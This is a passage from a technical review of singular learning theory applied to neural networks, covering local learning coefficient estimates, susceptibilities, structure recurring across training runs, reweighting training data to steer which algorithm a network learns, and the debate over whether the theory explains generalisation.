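
Another problem is that the estimates came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. The researchers couldn't use β = 1/ln n, the only value with a principled justification, because it made sampling unstable. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, point out that Watanabe's theorem also allows any constant multiple of 1/ln n, but this guarantee holds only as n becomes large, and in practice the estimates change with β.

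A formula from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, shows how strong the effect of the settings can be. If the loss is quadratic with curvature μ in some direction, and γ is the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint, that direction adds

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, when its true contribution is ½. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. At these settings a direction with a curvature of 10 counts for 0.25, and one with a curvature of 1 counts for only 0.045. If most directions in a language model are much flatter than that, the low totals are unsurprising.

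Ji and colleagues found a worse problem in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer came from the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. Pulling the samples toward the checkpoint strongly enough to prevent this left the loss with almost no influence on them. They therefore kept the samples within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. In that region, the loss was so close to quadratic that higher-order terms typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%.

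This result is awkward for the programme because SLT's distinctive contribution is a theory of landscapes that a quadratic approximation describes badly, yet ordinary curvature explained almost everything in the region where the measurement was trustworthy. The estimate also kept growing as Ji and colleagues raised the inverse temperature, because flatter and flatter directions began to count. At this scale, an LLC estimate is better understood as the number of directions that matter at a chosen resolution than as an approximation to a single true exponent. It can still be useful for comparing checkpoints if the resolution stays the same.

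In Ji and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the largest model with LLC estimates is the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. One estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU, so measuring all 154 public checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours. Researchers have applied a related method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers.

### Measuring one component at a time

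An LLC for the whole network cannot show where a change occurred. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) introduced two ways to narrow the measurement. The weight-refined LLC samples only the parameters in one component, such as an attention head, and freezes the rest. The data-refined LLC keeps the network the same but calculates the loss on different data, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two.

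Wang and colleagues applied these measurements to the small two-layer language model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The heads' curves began alike and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, and the groups matched the types that the team had identified independently by studying the heads' behaviour. Induction heads formed one group, for example, and heads that memorise common sequences of tokens formed another. In the second layer, LLCs were higher for heads that had memorised more sequences and lower for heads that followed a simple rule. The team could not confidently separate the groups using the final values alone. This result is some of the best evidence so far that studying development reveals something that studying the finished network does not.

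Measuring the LLC on different data added more detail. The two induction heads finished with nearly the same LLC on the training data, but one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions worsened most. For this head, those predictions involved more punctuation and special characters, as predicted.

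The measurements also led to a circuit that nobody had described before. To isolate simple patterns, the team used text predictions from a one-layer transformer as the data. From the third stage of training onwards, first-layer heads that had memorised simple sequences seemed to lose some of this information. The team suspected that these heads were starting to support second-layer heads. Interventions gave evidence for this in one second-layer head that matches brackets. That head came to depend on the first-layer heads when brackets were nested, at about the time the LLC curves suggested.

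The refined LLC requires researchers to choose the components in advance, and it can miss structure that several components share. In the earlier network with the loss (w₁w₂)², freezing either weight at zero makes the loss zero whatever the other weight does, so at the origin each weight has a refined LLC of 0, although together they have an LLC of 1/2. Ji and colleagues give an equivalent example with two components that serve as backups for each other, so removing either one has no effect but removing both destroys the output. Such backups occur in real models. In Pythia-1B, disabling all eight heads in the first layer did far more damage than the sum of the effects of disabling each one alone.

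Pythia-1B was also used to test whether geometry can identify the components that matter for a task. Using interventions alone, Ji and colleagues had identified 26 of its 144 components as the ones that complete sequences of brackets. At the end of training, LLC estimates for all 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the damage from disabling them. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, although the team had not identified the circuit for that setting. During training, changes in each component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was still 0.50 when each component's curvature was paired with the typical change in importance across the model, so most of the signal was a trend that the components shared.

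### Susceptibilities

The refined LLC shows how complex a component is on a given dataset. A susceptibility shows how the component would respond if the training data changed slightly. Suppose a small fraction h of the data comes from a new source, and let ΔL be the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. Choose a quantity φ to observe, such as the excess loss when only one head's weights vary, and write ⟨φ⟩ for its average over the posterior near the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes with h, divided by nβ. Since the posterior weights are proportional to exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)), differentiating at h = 0 gives

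χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Researchers estimate the covariance from samples of the original posterior, so they can use one set of samples to predict the effects of many changes to the data without retraining the network.

The formula holds in a model with one parameter w, loss w²/2 and observable φ = w. New data that add −hw to the loss move the minimum from 0 to h, so ⟨w⟩ changes at a rate of 1 with respect to h, and χ = 1/nβ. The covariance gives the same value, because −Cov(w, −w) is the variance of w, which is 1/nβ under the original posterior.

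Susceptibilities are closely related to the singular fluctuation, but they give a separate number for each pairing of a component with a kind of data. The singular fluctuation is a single total, so it loses the information about where the variation comes from.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, calculated susceptibilities for a transformer with 3 million parameters. Different heads had clearly different susceptibilities, and an analysis of the full table of responses separated groups of heads with known functions. The team named sampling quality as the main limitation, so susceptibilities share many of the LLC's difficulties. Susceptibilities also describe how the Bayesian posterior responds to new data, and a network trained with SGD might respond differently.

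Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, made much finer changes to the data, giving slightly more weight to a single token in its context. Tokens that produce similar responses across the model's components form clusters, and the tokens in a cluster tend to follow their contexts for similar reasons. To see whether the posterior mattered, the team replaced its samples with plain Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. The responses of the 32 components then became almost indistinguishable from one another, so the posterior samples must carry information about the components that plain noise lacks. However, the noise had the same size in every direction. Given what Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B, Gaussian noise that matches the curvature of the loss would be a stricter comparison.

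*Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the approach to the 9-billion-parameter reward model. The paper treats the table of susceptibilities as a linear map from changes in the data to changes in the model. Researchers can also use this map in reverse to choose training data.

### Are transitions too frequent or too large?

The founders had feared both, and the whole-model LLC provides little evidence on either question in larger models. In Pythia models with 160 million parameters or more, Urdshals and colleagues' estimates rise smoothly, without the plateaus that marked the stages in small transformers. Many small, overlapping transitions could produce such a curve, but so could gradual learning or a sampler with too little resolution. The measurements also begin at step 2,000, so they would miss any earlier changes.

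Refined measurements are a better response to the concern about size. In the two-layer transformer, the team used them to separate a change in the whole network into changes in particular heads, which could then be investigated by other means. The results from Pythia-1B are less encouraging. The curvature of its components rose and fell almost in unison, so it was little help in deciding where to look. The median correlation between pairs of components was 0.91 for curvature, compared with 0.47 for their effects on the task. A different measure, which counts the steep directions in a component instead of adding up their curvature, was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growing importance of the 26 components in the bracket circuit.

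Finer measurements could also make the problem of frequency worse. Ji and colleagues' study of one task involved 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint, and more kinds of data would multiply that number. Researchers would need an automatic way to decide which changes to examine. Clustering is a start because it sorts many curves or responses into fewer groups, but nobody has shown that it can identify an important change in a large model while the model is still training.

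In *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute asks which large-scale variables distinguish the phases of training, and suggests the loss and the LLC as candidates. It also asks whether developers could monitor such variables efficiently enough to intervene during large training runs, and whether the LLC can predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

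## What kind of structure forms, and does it recur across networks?

A measurement can show that part of a network has changed without showing what formed there. The founders also wanted to know what the new structure is in mathematical terms, how circuits relate to the geometry of singularities, and whether different networks develop the same structures. Most of the mathematical progress has been in settings simpler than a transformer, and the evidence on whether structures recur comes from small language models.

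### Training as the record of a program

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof and a program are two descriptions of one object. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", for example, one takes out B, takes out A, and joins them in the new order. The same three steps are a program that swaps the two items in a pair.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* suggested treating each transition in training as one such step. The history of transitions would give the form of the network's "program", and more perceptual, less universal knowledge would supply its content.

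One weakness of the analogy is that training can undo or repurpose what it built earlier, whereas every step of a proof stays in the proof. In the two-layer language model, some first-layer heads seemed to lose simple sequences as they began to support second-layer heads, and Carroll and colleagues' transformers learned a general solution and then moved away from it. A record of training would have to include such deletions. None of the experiments so far has reconstructed a network's computation from its transitions.

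### Turing machines as singularities

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) examine the link between programs and geometry in a setting where they can calculate both. Their programs are Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. A second machine simulates the program by looking up its rules on another tape.

Rule tables are discrete, so they do not form a landscape. Murfet and Troiani make the space continuous by replacing each entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible entries. Whenever the simulating machine looks up a rule, it may read the wrong value. The loss measures how badly the noisy program predicts the correct yes-or-no answers, and its minima include every ordinary program that gets all the answers right.

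The geometry around a correct program depends on which reading errors matter. For each input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of entry i changes the answer, and let wᵢ be the amount of error in that entry. Murfet and Troiani show that the loss has the same geometry as a polynomial H, which to second order is

H ≈ average over x of (Σ wᵢgᵢ(x))²

In a program with two entries and two equally likely inputs, misreading entry 1 might cause an error only on the first input, and misreading entry 2 only on the second. If each can do so in just one way, then H ≈ ½w₁² + ½w₂², and each entry contributes to H separately. If both misreadings instead cause an error on the same input, H ≈ ½(w₁ + w₂)², which depends only on the sum of w₁ and w₂, so the landscape is more degenerate.

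Features of a program affect this formula. If a program corrects any single error, every gᵢ is zero and the second-order terms vanish. In a one-parameter case, the loss might then start at w⁴ instead of w², which lowers the learning coefficient from 1/2 to 1/4. If a program handles different inputs with separate rules, those rules do not interact in H. Murfet and Troiani also work through a complete example, a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A.

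Two programs can therefore give identical answers but have different learning coefficients, so the Bayesian posterior can give more weight to one algorithm than the other. Murfet and Troiani call this view "structural Bayesianism".

The relation between errors and geometry is a theorem, but the broader claim that geometry reflects a program's internal structure rests on the worked examples, because nobody has a general formal definition of internal structure to check it against. The theorem also describes only the geometry around a single finished program, not how a learner moves from one program to the next, which the analogy with proofs would require. Whether the circuits of a trained transformer are similarly reflected in its loss landscape is a separate empirical question.

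### Patterns in sequence data

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet start from the data instead. They represent text as a table with a row for each context, a column for each continuation, and probabilities in the cells. A standard decomposition splits the table into modes, each of which pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across continuations.

Suppose two equally common contexts can each precede token a or token b. Token a has probability 0.5 + δ after one context and 0.5 − δ after the other. The table of these probabilities is the sum of two modes, one with 0.5 in every cell and one with δ or −δ in each cell. A model without the second mode always predicts 50/50, which raises its loss by about 0.37 if δ = 0.4 but only about 0.0002 if δ = 0.01.

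Chen and Murfet prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain threshold, assuming the model's gradients barely respond to those modes. An estimate therefore describes the landscape of a simplified "effective" data distribution that lacks the weakest patterns. A checkpoint from mid-training may be close to a minimum for this distribution even if it is not at a minimum for the full data, so its LLC can still be meaningful. The result also explains part of the estimate's dependence on the inverse temperature, which controls how fine a pattern the sampler can detect.

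The result also implies that a whole-model LLC estimate could miss behaviour that a model shows only in rare contexts, because such behaviour may depend on weak modes. The theorem is about what an estimate can detect, so it does not show which modes a trained transformer has learned or which circuits implement them.

### From data to generalisation

In their 2024 study of attention heads, Wang and colleagues proposed a correspondence between four kinds of structure: patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss landscape, the stages of learning, and the computations inside the finished network. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues conjectured a causal chain in which data shape the landscape, the landscape shapes training, training produces internal structure, and internal structure determines how the network generalises.

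They are motivated by the fact that most alignment training changes the data but doesn't control the later steps between data and behaviour. Even if the intended behaviour is the single best fit to the data, a simpler shortcut with a slightly higher loss can have most of the posterior probability for a time.

The best-established link in the chain is between data and the order of learning. Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks learn stronger patterns earlier, and small language models progress from pairs of tokens to longer sequences and then to induction. Evidence for the links that involve geometry comes mainly from the study of attention heads, which covered only one two-layer architecture.

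Alignment depends most on how internal structure affects generalisation, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say this link still lacks a clear mathematical account. They point out that networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on new data. Different internal algorithms would explain this, but the difference in behaviour is not enough to identify them.

### Do the same structures recur?

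The question about universality is both whether separately trained networks develop similar parts and whether their transitions follow shared power laws, as phase transitions in the same universality class do in physics.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) offer evidence in *Embryology of a Language Model* that similar parts recur. They used the same 3-million-parameter language model and calculated 16 susceptibilities, one per attention head, for each of 260,000 tokens in context. They then plotted the tokens with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep neighbours together, and repeated this at several checkpoints.

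The plot was long and thin, with tokens that the heads broadly promote at one end and tokens that they broadly suppress at the other. This axis accounted for 95% of the variance at the end of training. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, tokens that complete a repeated sequence moved to one side and the plot widened. The team also found a new "fin" of space and line-break tokens, arranged by how many of these tokens came immediately before them. The fin suggests that the network counts spaces, although the team did not find the mechanism.

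Three further training runs, with different initial weights and data order, produced plots with much the same layout, including a spacing fin. The heads responsible varied across the four runs. Two runs ended with one induction head and two ended with two, mostly at different positions in the second layer. The fin also developed differently, with its tokens breaking away from the main body partway through training in two runs but not in the others. The final arrangement therefore recurred more reliably than the path to it, which counts somewhat against the hope of inferring a network's program from its training history.

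All four runs shared an architecture, a tokeniser and a data distribution, so the common layout may owe more to the data than to any general principle of neural networks. The comparison also relied largely on the appearance of the plots. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports some evidence from different models, a comparison by Gordon and colleagues within the Pythia family. Half of the token clusters that susceptibilities revealed in a model with 14 million parameters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a separate interpretability method, had found in a model with 70 million.

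Finding the same parts in different networks is not evidence that the networks share a universality class in the physics sense. To test that claim, researchers would have to measure how some quantity scales near a transition in several architectures and check whether the exponents agree. The embryology study did not include this test, and the claim appears to be untested.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

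Wang and Murfet run the inference in the opposite direction and choose training data to produce a structure they want. Susceptibilities form a table χ, with a row for each measured property of the network and a column for each kind of data. If dh lists small changes in the weight given to each kind of data, the predicted changes in the network are, up to a constant factor,

dμ = χ dh

To produce a desired change dμ, one solves for the data:

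dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ and gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target. Some targets are unreachable because no reweighting of the available data moves the network in the required direction.

They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. Using susceptibilities from a fully trained network, they identified the tokens most closely tied to the circuit. They then trained four new networks at each of four settings, in which those tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual towards the loss. With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights, they formed earlier and more strongly, and networks with the fourfold weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

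The outcome is not very surprising, because a network is unlikely to learn to predict repeated sequences when training does not reward it. The four settings did not include a simpler baseline, such as down-weighting every repeated pair of tokens, so the experiment does not show what susceptibilities add. As a side effect, suppression also changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

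In the second, more impressive experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but was incorrectly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

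Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of networks that used each method. Both methods have zero training loss, so the one with the lower LLC has lower free energy and is favoured. In a simplified case, the best weight for an example is proportional to the difference between its effects on the two LLCs (its susceptibilities), so one adds examples that raise the LLC of the unwanted method more than that of the wanted one. These examples were recognisable near misses, such as a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets.

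They generated more strings of each type and trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. Both methods classify every added string identically, so the strings changed how the networks generalised without indicating which method to use. The "almost equal" strings also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but not for the intended reason. They were meant to raise the LLC of counting networks, but they lowered the LLC of all the networks, most of all those that checked nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation.

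The theory also predicts a more one-sided split between the two methods than the networks showed. Under the free energy formula, a difference of 1 in the LLC multiplies the posterior odds by n, so even a modest gap should leave almost no networks using the less favoured method. Yet training on the original data produced a mixture of the two. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the idea that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours is still a hypothesis.

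The 2023 aim was to stop dangerous capabilities or misaligned values from forming. Keeping induction heads out of a small network is a modest example of prevention. But Wang and Murfet already knew the circuit and had a finished network that contained it. In the bracket task, they also had examples of both methods to measure. A developer trying to prevent deception would know neither the circuit nor the relevant data, and would not want to train a deceptive model first. Measurements from a small trial model might help if its structures recur in the larger one, so universality matters in practice. Wang and Murfet also fixed the data before training and leave adjustment during training to future work. They caution that the connection between the quantities they control and safety properties needs further study.

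### Does SLT explain why networks generalise?

A network can usually express many functions that fit its training data. Most would fail on new data, yet training tends to find one that works. SLT seems to offer an explanation, because the posterior favours regions with a low learning coefficient, and a low coefficient means a simple model. The alignment researcher Joar Skalse, who attended the 2023 summit, disputed the last step. Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that this kind of simplicity depends on how a model turns parameters into functions, and need not match simplicity in any ordinary sense.

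Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters, in which the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter and the constant term is a product of five. Skalse claimed that f(x) = x⁴ therefore has a lower learning coefficient than the simpler f(x) = 1. This is not quite right, because both functions have λ = 5/2 once the data determine the whole polynomial. Each of the polynomial's five coefficients contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero, since a squared product such as (w₁w₂)² has the same exponent as a single square. The only advantage of x⁴ is in the logarithmic factor.

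The argument does hold for a smaller model, f(x) = ax + b³. Near f(x) = x, the loss behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, which gives λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near f(x) = 1, it behaves like a² + (b − 1)², which gives λ = 1. The sloping line is therefore simpler than the constant under SLT, only because b is cubed.

In the comments, Murfet was unsure which solution to Skalse's polynomial had the lower coefficient, but accepted that models of this kind exist. He answered that the learning coefficient measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, and was never meant to measure complexity independently of the model. Liam Carroll called the polynomial pathological and expected the two kinds of simplicity to go together in practice. Skalse agreed that they probably do in neural networks, but replied that this is an assumption SLT does not supply.

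Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that SLT does include a result about generalisation. When the number of data points n is large, the expected error of Bayesian prediction is about λ/n, so a λ of 100 and 10,000 data points give an error of about 0.01. Forré added that λ already reflects how parameters map to functions, which Skalse had said was missing from the theory. But the result is about ideal Bayesian learning with plenty of data, and Forré acknowledged that deep learning researchers usually want to know something else. Skalse thinks classical learning theory already solved the case of plentiful data. Another critique, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, warns that with finite data the theory's approximation errors could be enormous in models with many parameters. Murfet regards this as an empirical question, and the formula worked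 with a few hundred examples in the toy model of superposition.

By the end, Murfet and Skalse agreed on the main point, that SLT does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet thought the theory at least narrows the question to why networks have low learning coefficients and singular fluctuations on such data. Murfet conceded that introductory posts had led some readers to think SLT had solved the problem, and thought the theory's value for now lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

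Kosoy's complaint that SLT does not explain what is special about particular architectures concerns the same gap. In the review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Kosoy suggested two possible answers. One is a universality property that would explain why transformers, or something like them, are about as good as learning machines get. The other is a relation between an architecture's learning coefficients and an independently justified measure of simplicity.

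The comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* contain a rough attempt to answer each question. One commenter considered a network with four hidden units learning a task that a three-unit network could have generated. The spare unit leaves some parameters free, which lowers the learning coefficient, so networks should favour solutions that a smaller network could implement. Skalse replied that this helps only if real-world tasks resemble small networks. Another commenter noted that in physics a system's symmetries determine its universality class, and proposed that a network's symmetries might likewise matter more than the other details of its architecture. Skalse doubted this, because transformers generalise noticeably differently from LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. The results specific to neural networks that Murfet could cite at the time covered small networks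 with one common type of unit, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks, but not transformers.
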